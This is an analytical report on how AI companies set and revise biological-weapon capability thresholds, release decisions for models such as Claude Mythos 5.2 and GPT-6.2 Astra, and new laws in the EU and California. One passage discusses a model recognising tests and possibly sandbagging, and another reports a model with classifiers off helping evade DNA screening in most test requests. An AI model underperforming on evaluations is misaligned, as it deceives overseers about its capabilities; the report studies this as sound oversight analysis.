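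Senior people at the company make the final decision. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to leadership.

When Anthropic finds that a model has crossed CB-1, or may have, it applies safeguards. It uses classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also pays people who find ways around the classifiers, watches for misuse, and protects the model's weights from theft. With these measures in place, it judged the remaining risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

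### The first precautionary decisions

Anthropic made the first major decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports on ten kinds of test, including an uplift trial on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. Each group in the trial had only eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a plan. The group with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and under its policy that was enough to require the safeguards.

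In the same trial, the group using a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%. Anthropic released that model on the same day as the larger one, but under its ordinary safeguards. The tests therefore led to different decisions for the two models, although groups of this size can only roughly measure the difference between them.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on its own. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

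Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below the threshold so that it has time to prepare. It tested the Gemini 2.5 models with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended questions whose answers experts reviewed. In mid-2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could provide a great deal of relevant scientific information but could not consistently help someone through the most difficult stages. In August, it reported that a stronger version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the early-warning level for CBRN uplift 1, which meant the model might be near or past the threshold. Google DeepMind released it with additional safeguards.

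### Crossed, or not ruled out

A company needs evidence that a model has the dangerous capability to conclude that it has crossed a threshold, and evidence that the model lacks the capability to rule this out. Some results support neither conclusion, and in biology the range of such results is wide.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success. In a small trial, the model raises success by a factor of 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.7. Because the interval includes 2, the company can neither conclude that the model has crossed the threshold nor rule it out. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many participants. With the result it has, the company must add further safeguards before release if it has to show that the model is safe, but not if critics have to show that the model is dangerous.

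Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly accepted the second rule for their lower thresholds, for several reasons. Models began to outscore experts on knowledge tests, which removed the easiest way of showing that a model was safe. Trials that might have replaced those tests take time, and companies now release new models every few weeks or months. Wrongly deciding that a model has not crossed the threshold is also the worse mistake, because it could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm mostly inconveniences users.

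Caution also became easier, because a company that has built safeguards for one model can apply them to the next with little extra work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under the same ASL-3 standard as Opus 4, and in 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. By September, Anthropic wrote that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is sensible as risk management, but it means nobody may ever find out whether the earlier models had crossed the threshold.

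In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. By November, it had determined that its latest models met the Critical threshold. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI explained that one of the two conditions for Critical is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can observe this directly on computers they control, but no comparable test for a biological weapon would be both realistic and safe.

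### Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic has become less certain in its verdicts on its higher threshold. In June 2026, it found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. By the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also changed the threshold for novel weapons, so its successive verdicts may not all be based on the same criteria.

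Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as one model with two levels of protection, like its predecessor. Anthropic again found that the model fell short of CB-2. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of two planning exercises in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants, of whom 13 and 14 respectively said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an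 idea was.

These results show why a company cannot rely on one number to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The estimate of time saved almost doubled from one model to the next, so a company that looked only at that measure might conclude that the model was close to replacing a specialist. But the plans remained mostly impractical, and a company that looked only at feasibility would conclude that it was not.

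OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both High for biological capability. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate tests for High and Critical capability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose a little on the Critical tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

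One reason for his doubt is that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz had no evidence that Astra had done this in biology. But the possibility casts more doubt on a finding that a model is below a threshold than on a finding that it has crossed one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than fake one.

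OpenAI also tried some new tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of them at length. In one, the model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms with no guidance after the start. The second test is relevant to the part of the Critical threshold about making a threat without human intervention. But OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result, so no score on the test could show that Astra was Critical.

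In another new test, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to get ideas for novel threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. Anthropic's red-teamers had found much the same weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tended to return to the same design however they phrased their requests. The finding is more credible because two groups reached it with different companies' models. However, OpenAI's experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would guide it much more closely.

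| Model | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not ruled out | Below the threshold | Released with ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Below Critical | Released with safeguards for High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Early-warning level reached | No separate threshold | Released with additional safeguards |
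| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Restricted public version; looser version for vetted users |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | The same |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Below Critical | Released with safeguards for High |

### Do these decisions show that thresholds work?

Defenders of the thresholds can point out that companies added safeguards before anyone had proof of danger. Thresholds are meant to allow this, since proof might come only after an attack. The companies had also decided in advance what they would have to do if a model crossed a threshold, so they argued internally about the evidence rather than about whether to respond. The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI and Anthropic now check biology conversations on their most capable models and block some of them, which causes real problems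 for legitimate users.

Outside testing has also led to improvements. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, received access to Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio also switched off the classifiers to see whether the model itself would refuse to help evade DNA screening. Earlier models had refused every time, but Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this within days, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap could have affected the public only if someone got past the classifiers. However, the classifiers' results had given no sign that the model's own refusals, a second layer of protection, had nearly disappeared.

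Sceptics can argue that a company is no longer measuring anything if it treats every new model as having crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. Sixteen months later, it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1, a far more capable model, had done so. In Seoul, the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached. If the answer is still "possibly" after more than a year of testing, the threshold or the tests are probably at fault.

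The objection is more serious for the higher thresholds. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed the lower threshold still adds the safeguards, so its uncertainty does little harm. But Anthropic and OpenAI have found that their models fall short of the higher thresholds, and outsiders have to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 and thought such decisions were usually good. But he described the process as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He was not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

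On this evidence, the lower thresholds have helped companies decide when to start protecting their models, but they do not measure how dangerous a model is or how much more dangerous the next one will be. The higher thresholds have not yet served even the first purpose, because no company described here has found that a model crossed one in biology. Anthropic cautiously applied its additional restrictions on dual-use research to Mythos 5 and 5.1 without such a finding, so the formal threshold did not trigger the company's strongest biological safeguards.

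### Has a biological threshold stopped a release?

In every case described above, the company added safeguards, limited access, or both, and then released the model. The Seoul commitments allow this. Companies rarely announce release dates far ahead, so outsiders would not notice if a threshold delayed a model for a few weeks while the company finished its safeguards.

The clearest effect has been on who can use a model for what. Researchers who want Claude's full abilities in biology have to apply for access to Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, which also blocks some legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.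 The size of the reduction shows how much the first version had restricted ordinary users. It also shows that a company can greatly change the practical effect of a threshold without changing the threshold itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, and OpenAI still released them, with what it called "our strongest safeguards yet". A company might likewise release a model that crossed a higher biological threshold. Biology may be different, because software makers can repair a flaw that a model finds, while a society has no quick remedy for a new disease. But the Seoul commitments do not require companies to treat the two differently.

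### What the published reports leave out

Readers outside the companies depend on system cards and similar reports to judge these decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, gives the most detailed account of what they lack. The paper, which drew on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, found that many reports gave too little information about how a company ran its tests, what the results were, and how those results affected its decision.

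Some omissions make a score impossible to interpret. A company may report that a model did better than the average human without saying how expert the humans were, or may give no human comparison. It may test only a version with safeguards, which makes the model look less dangerous. It may also change a public benchmark without fully explaining how. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. The new version was harder and more realistic, but outsiders could no longer compare its scores directly with other published results.

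The standard has six parts: the threat that a test is relevant to, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans performed, and what the company concluded. For a reader who wants to check a threshold decision, a few of the questions matter most:

- What result would show that the model has the dangerous capability, or that it does not?
- Which version of the model did the company test, and which safeguards were active?
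- How many times did it run the test, and how uncertain is the result?
- What evidence would have changed its conclusion, and did it write this down beforehand?
- How long did it have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone involved disagree?

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 covers several of these questions. It states what score counts as notable on each CB-1 test, identifies which tests used the helpful-only version, and includes the chemist's score of 0 for the model. Mowshowitz's complaint about the next card concerns the first and fourth questions, the two whose answers would let an outsider predict a decision rather than just read about it afterwards. OpenAI's simulated laboratory test has the same gap.

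SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI had received the preliminary findings two weeks earlier and had already acted on the most important one, so four days may have been enough in this case. If the final report had revealed a new and serious problem, OpenAI would have had very little time to deal with it.

When details are too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The public would then know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence. However, the standard covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could follow it completely and still have used tests that reveal little about whether a novice could make a weapon.

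## How thresholds were revised and where law now requires them

The UK and Republic of Korea governments included a clause in the Seoul commitments that lets a company change its approach as the science develops, if it publishes its reasons. For every revision since May 2025, the company should therefore have announced the change and given a reason that accounts for the particular words it changed. Saying only that the science is still young is not enough, because the clause is already based on that premise.

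Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They added that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them.

The table compares the old and new wording in the main revisions. The newer texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), xAI's policy of August 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 kept a threshold that Anthropic had rewritten in version 3.3.

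| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Significant help for "a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One CBRN level | A second, lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" |
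| xAI, August 2025 | Example cut-offs on four biology benchmarks | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| Anthropic, February 2026, known weapons | Help to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon, compared with the online resources of 2023 | Help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, with no stated baseline |
| Anthropic, February 2026, novel weapons | Substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help for threat actors, with possible damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
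| Anthropic, May 2026, novel weapons | The February wording | Ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, with possible damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold covers more people than the old one and any kind of help, not just help with protocols. But whether a model crosses it depends on reference scenarios that neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 describes, so nobody outside the company can check. Under the old threshold, an outside biologist could have formed a view on whether a model gave significant help with laboratory protocols.

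Google DeepMind said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. That purpose does not explain why scenarios replaced protocols. The framework itself listed the dates of earlier versions but not what had changed.

Most of the listed changes in version 3.1 that affect biology make the framework stricter. Besides adding the lower level, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for models above the CBRN threshold, to better protect the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also closed a gap that the list does not mention. Under version 3.0, a model past the threshold was acceptable "if, for example," its safeguards and security were adequate. Version 3.1 omits "for example", so adequate safeguards and security are now the conditions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety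 Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it would choose benchmarks and set thresholds in a later version. Readers could expect the numbers to change, but had no warning that the kind of limit would. According to the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the biggest change was that the replacement dropped the draft's evaluation thresholds. METR disagrees and still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds. METR's tallies also show that xAI improved by adding conditions for halting deployment between March and December 2025.

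xAI has replaced the August document twice, so readers should not assume that the limit of 1 in 20 still applies. In its framework of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) distinguished a model's dual-use capabilities from its vulnerability to users who try to get around its safeguards. The August limit had blurred that distinction. The framework of 30 June 2026 warns that xAI (2026) expects "significant changes" as its models improve, in a passage that follows Google DeepMind's wording almost exactly.

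### OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta changed their biological thresholds less in 2025. In December, METR was still quoting version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the four risk levels that Microsoft had published in February. It also quoted Amazon's rule that a model needs safeguards if it crosses a threshold, and Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

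Meta later changed its threshold wording to "substantially contribute", which makes the threshold much easier to cross because a Meta model can now reach the Critical level even if a rival has a similar model.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since publishing it in March 2025, and the second rewrite is the hardest revision to judge. In April 2026, the company acknowledged in a system card that many models already met the threshold if it was read literally. It replaced the wording on 26 May, and in June it found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

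The new wording lowers the harm required to meet the threshold, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it, but raises the capability required. The model must now let a well-funded team do without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas significant help was previously enough. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and compares it with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. These details make the threshold more specific than either of its predecessors.

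Anthropic announced the change and gave its reason in half a sentence, "to better track the threat model of concern". That barely meets the Seoul clause. The system card contains a fuller explanation, but someone who read only the list of changes would not learn that models had arguably passed the old threshold.

The threshold for known weapons became less specific in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A model must now help with both getting a weapon and using it to cross the threshold, whereas either was enough before, and the 2023 baseline is gone. This has had little practical effect so far because Anthropic already treats its leading models as having crossed this threshold.

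### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies did.

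Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended this. The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic could therefore follow its own plan and still fall short of what it recommends for every developer.

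Anthropic explained that biological tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and to security measures that no company could achieve alone. It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

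This is the fullest account any company has given of a revision. But the ambiguity of the tests is a poor reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic had already dealt with uncertain results by adding safeguards as a precaution, and it reports that this was feasible at reasonable cost. The decision rests mainly on the argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

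That argument is weaker when a company is ahead. If a company has the only model that can replace a scarce specialist, withholding it would keep that ability from attackers, at least for a while. Anthropic accepts this in an appendix, where it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. However, both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines by their effect on AI research, so a model could cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering either promise.

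In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but it did not restore an obligation to do so.

### The pause and the Seoul promise

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below the thresholds, and the UK government repeated this promise in its press release. The promise has no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

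Anthropic has two possible defences. The first is the clause on revisions, because Anthropic publicly explained why its approach had changed. This defence works if "approach" includes whether a company will stop at all. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only how a company keeps its promises, such as which tests it runs, and the promise to stop remains. The narrower reading fits the text slightly better, because the clause allows changes in the companies' approaches to "meeting" the outcomes, but the wording is loose enough for Anthropic to rely on the broader reading.

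The second defence is that Anthropic never promised to stop regardless of its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But an earlier essay on such commitments had stated that "if needed, we will delay" development or deployment, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought it would be strange to read this as applying only if other groups also delayed. The same objection applies to paragraph IV, because a company's warning in its own policy does not add an exception to a separate promise it made to two governments.

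So Anthropic met the duty to explain itself, but its policy no longer contains an equivalent of the last sentence of paragraph IV. This is a change to the written policy, and nobody has shown that the company released a model whose risk it considered intolerable. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, and it has since found that none of its models crossed the upper biological threshold.

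### Risk relative to competitors

Anthropic's obligations depend on its rivals, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also take competitors' weaker safeguards into account when they choose their own. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The companies have different checks on this kind of reasoning. OpenAI has to announce any such change and remain more protective than the competitor. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to alert the public. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to existing risk. Google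 DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and does not promise to publish the comparison.

Google DeepMind has also loosened its rule on security. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, it can lower its recommended security level if similar public models have weaker security, and it no longer needs to find that those models have caused no demonstrable harm. It may also accept lower security if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", although it must still find the remaining risk of the release acceptable.

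Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. Suppose three companies have models that would help a novice equally. The first releases its model with weak safeguards. The second then decides that its model adds little risk, and saves money by relaxing its safeguards to slightly above the first company's level. The third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. Each decision is defensible in isolation, but together they give a novice three poorly protected models to choose from, and two would still be available if one company later improved its safeguards.

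### Learning or retreat

Defenders of the revisions can say that companies wrote their first thresholds before they had much experience testing models against them. The phrase "significant help" turned out to cover models that did not seem very dangerous, and a policy that companies could not correct would soon have been useless. Critics can reply that companies made the corrections just as their models approached the thresholds, when strict thresholds had become burdensome.

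Timing alone can't show whether a company revised a threshold to fit its model, because a company learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it. If Anthropic had published whether Claude Mythos 5 crossed the February threshold as well as the May one, readers would know whether the change affected the outcome. It would also help if companies gave the revised wording to outside experts before they had results for the next model, so that they couldn't fit the threshold to those results.

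Another sign that a company is learning is whether its changes go in both directions, since it should sometimes find that it was too lax. The record is mixed but not bad. Google DeepMind added a lower threshold and stronger security, Meta made its test easier to meet, and Anthropic lowered the amount of harm that its upper threshold requires. In version 3.2, Anthropic also gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

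The changes to what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold look more like a retreat. Most of the important ones give companies more room to continue, and Anthropic itself cites competition as the reason. Its new policy offers a way to check whether that explanation was sincere. If competitors adopt strong safeguards and Anthropic then delays a highly capable model until it has matched them, the problem was one of coordination, but the critics were right if it finds another reason to go ahead.

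### The EU Code of Practice

As companies loosened some of their commitments, legislators made similar ones mandatory. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the Code of Practice.

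Under Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, signatories must define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore have to consider biological risk, which companies could leave out under the Seoul commitments.

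Under the rule about an unreached tier, Amazon would need to define another biological threshold once a model crosses its only one. OpenAI and Anthropic each already have a higher threshold that their models have not crossed. A limit on how many restricted questions a model answers, like xAI's of August 2025, would not satisfy the rule, because it measures safeguards rather than capability.

"Measurable" is also a stricter word than any in the Seoul text, though the code does not define how much help with a weapon is too much. The public may not be able to see how a company has interpreted the word, since signatories have to publish at most a summary.

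### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The part that METR quotes requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. This is a much lower level of harm than most companies had in mind. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory definition in a separate compliance framework. Understanding what Anthropic must do under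 Californian law therefore requires reading that framework as well as its better-known policy.

SB 53 also turns the Seoul clause on revisions into a legal duty. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to halt a release above a stated test result clearly breaks that promise if it releases anyway. It would be hard to break a statement that the company "may" use a threshold, which is the wording xAI (2025) used in August. The penalty could therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks. It is also small relative to their revenue.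 The framework duties and the penalty apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | Not mentioned | CBRN always considered | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Thresholds | Set by the company; a breach should be possible to assess | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Set and described by the company |
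| Publication | Framework, with exceptions | Summary, if necessary | Framework, with redactions |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company subject to both the European rules and the Californian law has to write a measurable threshold for the AI Office and publish a framework in California. Neither law clearly requires it to publish the measurable threshold, so the public may see only a vague version.

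### Which signatories the laws reach

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on thresholds. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance another way. IBM and Mistral had not published safety frameworks for severe risks under the Seoul commitments, but the code covers them if they offer a model with systemic risk in Europe.

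SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. All of them have duties such as transparency reports and incident reporting, but only those above the revenue limit must also publish and follow a framework. Among the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the most likely to have to do this, while smaller ones such as Magic and Inflection probably do not.

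The least affected signatories are mostly based elsewhere. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no frameworks by December 2025, and both laws would apply to them only if they offered a sufficiently large model in the relevant market. The framework duties in SB 53 also depend on revenue. A company could release a smaller model that gives a novice the same help with a biological weapon and remain outside the Californian law altogether.

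## Whether the deadline produced or improved the thresholds

The deadline very probably made several companies publish a safety framework in February 2025 rather than later or never. It did less to bring biology into those frameworks, because developers already treated biological weapons as a standard example of severe risk. There is little sign that it improved the biological thresholds.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If the deadline caused companies to publish frameworks, first frameworks should cluster around the date, companies should cite the Seoul promise as a reason, and similar developers that made no promise should have published less. If it led companies to cover biology, biological thresholds should be more common in frameworks written after Seoul than in earlier ones. If it improved the thresholds, companies that already had one should have made it clearer by February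 2025, and newcomers should have written thresholds at least as good.

### The cluster in February 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver each published a first framework between September 2023 and January 2025, about one company every three and a half months. In November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, METR found only three detailed policies, plus Magic's shorter one. Six more companies published in February 2025, and NVIDIA followed by late March. METR's December 2025 edition listed the same twelve companies as in the spring.

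Signatories published six frameworks in one month, and then only NVIDIA published one by December. That pattern would be unlikely if good practice were spreading gradually, but it fits companies wanting to meet a deadline. The deadline also seems to have stopped having an effect once it passed, since the six original signatories that had no framework in February still had none in December.

The companies' own statements support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Meta, G42, Amazon and Microsoft all connected their frameworks to Seoul, but such statements are easy to make and earn a company some credit, so they are weak evidence on their own. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that the document "helps satisfy" both the Seoul commitments and an earlier set of promises to the White House. But Anthropic had published its first policy eight months before Seoul, so it would have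 had a framework anyway.

Google DeepMind's first framework is harder to classify. It appeared four days before the companies announced their commitments, so the deadline cannot have caused it. The summit may have prompted its publication, because the company planned to discuss the framework there. If so, a government can get a company to publish a framework by inviting it to a summit, even before the company commits to anything.

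### Developers that never signed

There is no evidence from Chinese companies that the deadline had an influence, because signing the commitments made no visible difference to whether they published a framework. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but published none. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading developers, neither signed nor published one, according to Stelling and colleagues. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 even though it had not signed.

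Twelve of the seventeen signatories outside China published. Hardly any non-signatories are available for comparison, because nearly every leading developer outside China had signed.

Fifteen companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023, seven at first and then eight more, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Ten of these sixteen companies also signed in Seoul, and eight of the ten published a framework. The other six were Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and none of them is on METR's list. The comparison suggests that the Seoul deadline led companies to publish frameworks, but it is not a fair test because several of the six mainly build products on other companies' models and had less reason to write a framework about frontier models.

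### Other possible causes

The White House commitments may help to explain the frameworks that existed before Seoul. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight promises, the first of which was to test models for risks including CBRN weapons. OpenAI wrote in its beta framework that the document was one more way of meeting these promises. The promises do not explain the cluster of frameworks around the Seoul deadline, because they did not include a framework with thresholds. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made their White House promises in July 2023 but published no framework until the month the Seoul promise fell due, more than eighteen months later.

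The UK government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its guidance recommended "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do as models reach dangerous capabilities. This request influenced the wording of at least one framework. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling had informed its approach. By version 2.0, it had replaced that term with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which is closer to the wording of the Seoul commitments. But the request did not lead Amazon, Meta or Microsoft to publish capability thresholds at the time.

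European law might have had a similar effect. Experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice in the winter of 2024–25, and a company that expected to need a framework for Europe may have found it easier to write one early. However, the legal duties did not begin until August 2025. If they had been the main cause, more companies should have published their first frameworks that summer, but METR's list did not grow.

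The Frontier Model Forum helped its members with their frameworks, and all six met the deadline. But its guidance came after Seoul, so it was partly a way of meeting the commitment rather than an independent cause. The Forum's help also does not explain why Cohere, G42 and xAI, which were not among the six, published in the same month.

The members' record may reflect the companies more than the Forum. Wang and colleagues scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, and the six Forum members scored highest, with at least 60% each. They were therefore already the most forthcoming companies before the February cluster, on promises that had no comparable deadline. Some of them might have published a framework in 2025 even without a deadline.

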